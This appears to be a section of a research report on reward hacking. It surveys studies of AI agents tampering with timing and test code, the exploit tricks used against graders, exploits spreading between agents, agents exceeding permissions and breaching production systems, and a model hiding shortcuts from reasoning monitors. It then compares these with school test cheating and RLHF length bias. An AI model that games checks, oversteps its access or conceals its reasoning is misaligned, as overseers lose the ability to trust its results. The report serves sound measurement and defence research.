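An average rate can hide large differences between tasks. In a test summarized in OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR found reward hacking in about 1% of o3's attempts. On one task, where o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, METR found that it successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts, or 21%. In some of those attempts, o3 replaced the timing functions so that they recorded a very short running time. With only 24 attempts, the true rate could be from about 7% to 42%, but it is clearly above 1%.

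Agents may tamper more often on speed tasks because a false time can beat any honest result, as the fake diamonds did in the grid world. Consistent with this, Thaman found that o3's exploit rate was 14.5% on tasks about making programs faster and 7.5% on the data pipelines.

Honest work can also go unrewarded because the grader is faulty. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested eight models from 2026 on nine difficult programming problems whose checkers reject some valid solutions or contain wrong data. The models hardcoded answers or edited the tests in 23.6% of runs. They almost never did so on nine other difficult problems with sound checkers, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating.

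The 23.6% figure overstates how often models in general would cheat on such problems, because the study left out six models that cheated in less than 8% of runs. The rate also ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across the nine problems.

The study then gave the models a tool for reporting a faulty test to an independent authority, which lowered the rate to 15.0%. A written policy against reward hacking lowered it to 9.7%, and the two together lowered it to 5.3%. The models still solved about half of the problems. All the exploits remained available, but models with the tool could now report the test when a correct solution failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, cheated more often with either the tool or the policy alone, and less often only with both.

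*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a test might expect a function to return 5 where the description requires 4. The agents can read and edit the tests but have instructions to follow the description. An agent that follows the description fails the tests, so any pass must come from an exploit.

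GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% when they came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems. The comparison doesn't show why the rates differ, because the SWE-bench agents also had more tools and files, and possibly more ways to cheat. Neither rate is comparable to Thaman's, because Thaman's agents could have succeeded honestly.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when the instructions were strict. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that included instructions to stop and point out faulty tests. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The tests and the ways to cheat were the same in each case. The high rates with loose prompts may partly reflect confusion about what the user wanted, since the loosest prompt required a solution that followed the description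 and passed all the tests, which was impossible.

Giving agents the option to stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

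Zhong and colleagues also found that models differ in how many methods they use. On the same tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular tests, returned objects that compare as equal to any expected answer, and wrote functions that return a different result on a second call. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods open.

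### Finding out which route led to a pass

On ordinary tasks, unlike impossible ones, a pass doesn't show whether the agent used an exploit. Among the runs with exploits where Thaman could see the agent's reasoning, 72% contained an explicit justification for the shortcut, so a search for such statements would have missed the other 28%. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

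Another method is to grade the same work twice, with a leaky grader and a strict one, as Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) do in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The leaky grader runs the agent's code and files inside a standard testing program, which three known tricks can fool. A submission can end the testing program early with a signal for success, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The strict grader runs the submitted code in a separate process, calls the required function directly and compares its output with the expected answer as text, so none of the three tricks works.

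Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed exploit only if it contains one of the tricks, passes the leaky grader and fails the strict one. No single condition is enough, because a trick in the code may never run, and the strict grader may reject a program for an unrelated reason.

| Known trick in the code | Leaky grader | Strict grader | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Fail | The trick produced the pass |
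| Yes | Pass | Pass | The program passes without the trick |
| No | Pass | Fail | An unknown trick, or an unrelated problem with the strict grader |
| No | Pass | Pass | A correct program, or copied answers that both graders accept |
| Yes | Fail | Fail | The trick didn't work |

The second row resembles the vault with a safe diamond and rigged sensors, and Hu and colleagues don't count it as an exploit. It would probably count as one under Thaman's rules, which are based on what the agent did.

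Neither grader catches copied answers, which is a more serious gap. Both use the same test inputs, so a program that contains the expected outputs instead of computing them passes both. Hu and colleagues found that this was the main reason two of the models they trained passed the strict grader at all. Detecting such programs would require new test inputs.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) ties its measurement more closely to the outcome. Its agents repair faults in running business software, such as an online shop. Some older benchmarks count a fault as repaired once the alert clears or every service is running again, which an agent could achieve without a lasting repair. Incident-Arena keeps sending traffic to the system for three minutes after the agent stops, and measures speed and errors. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks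 that protected data is intact and that the agent made only permitted changes.

These checks catch shortcuts such as emptying a queue of waiting requests or switching off the traffic. They also catch honest repairs that don't last, so failing them doesn't prove that an agent cheated. Before using a task, Fu and colleagues confirm that a correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails, and they have other agents try to cheat the grader. The best configuration of model and software passed in 64.3% of its attempts at the 20 tasks. Fu and colleagues also cite SWE-Marathon, another benchmark, where agents bypassed the grader in 10.2% of runs.

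### Exploits that spread between agents

Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether coding agents pick up exploits from one another. They gave small models documents about how the testing program works, then trained them with rewards from the leaky grader until the models used the exploits regularly. Next, they showed other agents these models' passing submissions as reference material. The submissions came from tasks other than the one the agent was working on, so it couldn't just copy an answer.

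The table gives the share of the second group's submissions that were confirmed exploits.

| Model shown the references | Configuration file, 3 references | Configuration file, 10 references | Early exit, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
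| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The leaky grader would have accepted these tricks from any of the models, with or without the references. When the references came from models that had only read the documents or had only received the reward training, almost no exploits spread. So the references changed how often the agents used an exploit but added no new exploits to the environment. The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of a test set-up, as Hu and colleagues suggest, while a command that ends the program early has no obvious purpose.

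Some weaker models may have had low rates because they did not understand the trick or could not use it. That explanation is unlikely for GPT-5.5, which is strong at programming but almost never adopted the trick.

Hu and colleagues then passed the work along a chain, so that each agent saw only what the previous one had written. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually reduced the share of exploits. On tasks that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, exploits often persisted after their original source had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit trick even became more common from one agent to the next, and the code contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it. As in Thaman's benchmark, exploits were more common where tasks were harder to solve honestly.

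Code review reduced the number of exploits in the final work, whether the programmer agent or a separate agent did the reviewing. But separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Recent models

Thaman's 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have had more chances to do damage. In 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, some of the tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised.

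OpenAI later built an evaluation of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The evaluation measures whether an agent exceeds its permissions, not whether it raises a score without doing the task.

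Anthropic has also tested its models on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

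In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan compared how often models from several developers exploited the evaluation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same 25 scenarios. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. With five repetitions of each variant, 0.8% may represent only one or two runs.

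Gray Swan's definition is also broad. In one of its scenarios, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage, and a model did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. The model achieved the measured result but caused harm in the process. Thaman's rules might not count this as an exploit.

Not everyone thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is as well behaved as its score suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that users have to worry about reward hacking, and that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a count, but it doesn't contradict Gray Swan's result. Producing an answer that an AI grader overrates is a form of gaming that a test for tampering and crossed boundaries could easily miss.

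## Studies that divide a rise in a score among its causes

Exploit rates don't show how much of an agent's score came from exploits, since one exploit may earn full marks and another nothing. Similarly, when a school district's test scores rise, some of the rise may come from pupils who read better and some from teachers who drilled old test questions. To divide the rise between these causes, researchers have to estimate how much each contributed instead of counting them.

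### Two ways to divide a gain

One way is to find a second measure of the same outcome that nobody has tried to raise. If both measures use the same scale, then

share of the gain through the outcome = gain on the second measure / gain on the first

If scores rise by ten points on a test that decides teachers' pay, and by four points on another test of the same subject, about 40% of the gain reflects better knowledge of the subject. Helff and colleagues made a similar comparison by grading their model's answers about trains with both the original verifier and a stricter one.

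The accuracy of the 40% estimate depends on the second test. If the two tests share a question format, practice with that format raises scores on both, and the estimate is too high. If the second test includes material that the schools don't teach, the estimate may be too low.

The other way is to hold a suspected cause fixed. A researcher who thinks a chatbot's scores rose because its answers got longer can compare answers of the same length from before and after training, and any gain that remains didn't come from length.

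The number of ways to raise a score depends on how finely an analyst divides them, but their combined share of a rise in the score does not. If an analyst splits "drilling" into three kinds of drilling, the list grows by two, and the three shares still add up to drilling's original share.

### Test scores in schools

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, distinguish meaningful score gains from inflated ones and classify seven ways in which teachers respond to a test with serious consequences. Three of the seven produce real learning (teaching for more hours, working harder and teaching more effectively), and one, cheating, produces none.

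The other three can improve learning or inflate scores. Teachers may shift time towards the material on the test, match their lessons to official standards, or coach pupils on details of the test such as its question formats. Shifting time helps pupils if the tested material matters more than what it replaces, but it inflates scores if the neglected material is part of what the test is supposed to represent. A little coaching can let pupils show what they already know, but a lot of it takes time away from the subject.

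A second test can show how much of a rise is inflated. In Kentucky in the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test, which carried rewards and penalties for schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that the state's results on a national test without such consequences didn't rise over the same period. Brian Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, also defines inflated scores as those that don't carry over to other tests.

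Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explore whether single questions can take the place of a second test when there isn't one. The idea is to look for questions that have become easier over the years compared with the rest of the test, which may be a sign of drilling. They call separating real gains from inflated ones one of the most pressing and difficult problems in their field.

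### Cheating in Chicago

Cheating is easier to isolate than coaching, because a supervised retest removes it. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) used test results from Chicago to estimate how many classrooms had a teacher or administrator who cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One is a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain the next year. The other is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of consecutive questions. In honest classes the two signs should be almost unrelated, so few classes would show both by chance. They calculated how many more classes showed both signs than chance would explain and, depending on the cutoffs, found cheating in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year.

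The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses a lot of moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated such cheating by correcting six answers for half of a class, the method detected fewer than 60% of the cases.

In spring 2002 Chicago's schools let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard units.

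| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost 56% of their gain in reading and 36% in mathematics. Cheating may not account for all of this loss. Randomly chosen classes also lost 2.3 points of a gain of 14.5, and a class picked for its large gain will often do less well the next time. But classes that had large gains and weren't suspected of cheating kept nearly all of them, so luck can't explain most of the difference.

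These shares apply only to the suspected classrooms. Jacob and Levitt estimate that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms on any single test. The most suspicious classes lost 16.2 points in reading. If 2% of classrooms each gained that much by cheating, the city's average would rise by about 0.3 points. The Chicago Reporter cites an earlier estimate by the two researchers that cheating accounted for at most 10% of the city's gains between 1993 and 1999. The rest isn't all learning, since a retest doesn't remove the effects of coaching.

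Jacob and Levitt also write that school staff can game the system along "a virtually infinite number of dimensions". They cite research that found schools gave pupils more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing. There can therefore be endless ways to raise scores even if any one of them has only a small effect. Incentives mattered more than the number of ways available. After 1996 Chicago put schools with low scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a grade if they failed. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classes but not in the others, although teachers could already have altered answer sheets before the change. Cheating was also 65% less likely in classes that combined several grades, where a teacher would have needed the answers to more than one version of the test.

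### Longer answers

In reward learning, the first well-known attempt to divide a gain among its causes concerned the length of chatbots' answers. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly on it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three such training runs with models of seven billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The answers got longer in all three. In the WebGPT run, which used general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

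Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, to separate the effect of length from other causes. They compared the average reward before and after training within each group, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

In a small example, 80 of 100 answers before training are short and score 1 on average, and 20 are long and score 3, so the overall average is 1.4. After training, 20 are short and score 1.2, and 80 are long and score 3.2, so the average is 2.8. The average has doubled, but answers of the same length improved by only 0.2, which is 14% of the 1.4 gain. The other 86% comes from the shift to long answers.

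In the real runs, the share of the gain in score that didn't come from longer answers was 2.0% for WebGPT, 27.2% for RLCD (a set of conversations) and 53.4% for Stack (a set of technical questions). Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, so they couldn't grow much.

The 2% figure is unreliable because few of the WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with models trained under a stronger penalty, which kept them closer to their starting point. The share of the rise in score not due to length was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 19.1% for RLCD and 56.5% for Stack.

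These figures don't measure how much of the gain came from better answers and how much came from raising the score without improving the answers. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and answers of the same length can score higher for bad reasons, such as a more confident tone.

Singhal and colleagues also trained models with length as the only reward. Other language models, used as judges, rated these models' answers better than the starting model's in 56% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the task. Answers from models trained the ordinary way did about equally well, at 58% to 63%.

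A preference for long answers can't fully explain the judges' choices. Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. For WebGPT and RLCD, these were even longer than the answers from length training, but the judges preferred them only 48% and 52% of the time. Training on length must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged padding and led to more descriptive answers.

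### Approval without correctness

Correctness separates the two kinds of route more cleanly than length does. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks with known right answers and paid people to judge the results under time pressure. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

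People approved the models' work more often after training, but correctness barely rose. The evaluators also made more mistakes, and the two changes together show where the extra approval came from. Each additional wrong answer that people approve adds one approval and one mistake. Each additional right answer that they approve adds one approval and removes one mistake. If correctness stays the same, then

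change in wrong answers approved = (rise in approval + rise in mistakes) / 2

change in right answers approved = (rise in approval − rise in mistakes) / 2

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published figures. All the numbers are percentage points of all answers.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' mistakes | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
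| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | about +14 | about 0 |

For programs, almost all of the rise in approval came from wrong programs. In the middle row, wrong answers account for 180% of the rise. The share exceeds 100% because people also approved fewer right answers, which lowered the score. The formulas leave out the slight rise in correctness, but each point of it would move only half a point from the wrong answers to the right ones.

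In the programming task, the score rose because the model gamed the measure. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people tested programs with two or three simple cases, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A correct program had to pass all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test its evaluators thought of, and its code was harder to read.

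When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. So the models could have become more correct in both experiments, but doing so did little to increase approval.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October, describes a more recent example. During a training run, developers accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it took. That is one outcome route and one measurement-side route, so counting them gives no reason to expect the model to take one rather than the other.

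Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was cheating much less.

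The silent share could have risen while the total number of shortcuts fell, if the model had given up most of the shortcuts it used to mention and kept the silent ones. That would not be bad news, but the second measure, based on the solutions, rules it out. The table uses a starting total of 100 shortcuts, and its last column is based on the assumption that this total rose in proportion to the suspicious features.

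| | Start of training | End, if only mentioned shortcuts had disappeared | End, if shortcuts rose by 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 31 | 126 |
| Mentioned | 89 | 20 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 11 | 46 |
| Silent share | 11.2% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall of 61% refers to words, and a model can still mention a shortcut while writing less about it. Treating the frequency of these words as the number of shortcuts times the words per shortcut gives

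0.39 = 1.26 × 0.31

so the model wrote about 69% less about each shortcut. Words about shortcuts that it considered but didn't take would also count, which makes this a rough figure.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, hacking-related terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning hacking. The penalty may not have caused the 26% rise in suspicious solutions, because reinforcement learning can make exploits more common without it.

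Commenting on the same figures, Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, so some models may be able to leave things out more easily than others.

### Shares of variance and shares of a gain

Psychologists have also long divided scores among their causes, but what they usually divide is the differences between people, not a gain. A person's score on an anxiety questionnaire depends on how anxious the person is, which is the trait, and on how the person tends to fill in questionnaires, which is an effect of the method. To separate the two, researchers measure several traits in several ways, for example anxiety and sociability by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. If the questionnaire and the friends agree on who is anxious, the agreement points to the trait. If questionnaire scores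 for unrelated traits rise and fall together, this points to the method. When trait, method and random error are independent,

variance of the score = trait variance + method variance + error variance

In 1987 Joseph Cote and Ronald Buckley pooled 70 datasets of this kind. They estimated that, on average, traits accounted for about two fifths of the variance, methods for a quarter and random error for a third.

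If an employer only selects the applicants with the highest scores, traits supply two fifths of the rise. With normal distributions, the trait's share of these applicants' lead over the average applicant equals its share of the variance. The same is true for an agent that selects among candidates whose score is the goal plus an error.

A cause's share of the variance in a score need not match its share of a rise once somebody can change the causes. Suppose that differences in knowledge account for 90% of the variance in a test, and differences in test technique for 10%. An hour of lessons raises a class's score by half a point, while an hour of drilling in technique raises it by two. A teacher who has ten hours and cares only about the score will spend them all on drilling. The score rises by 20 points, all of it from technique, which accounted for only a tenth of the variance. A cause that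 never varied before, such as a grading script, can also supply the whole gain, although it accounted for none of the variance.

A cause's share of the variance in a score depends on how much that cause has differed between past cases, while its share of a gain depends on how much it changes under pressure to raise the score. In the model of an agent that spreads its effort over several routes, the shares of the gain depend on how productive each route is, not on past variation.

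Squaring the correlations in the two studies of RLHF allows a rough comparison, because a squared correlation gives the share of variance in one quantity that another accounts for. The table shows the squared correlation between length and reward from Singhal and colleagues, and between correctness and human ratings from Wen and colleagues.

| Task | Cause | Share of variance | Share of the gain |
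|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Length | 52% | 98% |
| RLCD | Length | 45% | 73% |
| Stack | Length | 30% | 47% |
| Programs | Correctness | 24% | about 0% |

For length, the two columns put the tasks in the same order, so the correlations were some guide to where length would matter most, but they understated its share of the gain for every task. The correlation was a worse guide for programs, because people's ratings depended partly on correctness, yet correctness contributed almost nothing to the rise in approval. This is probably because a model needs much less training to learn to write longer answers, or to pass two easy tests, than to learn to write correct programs.
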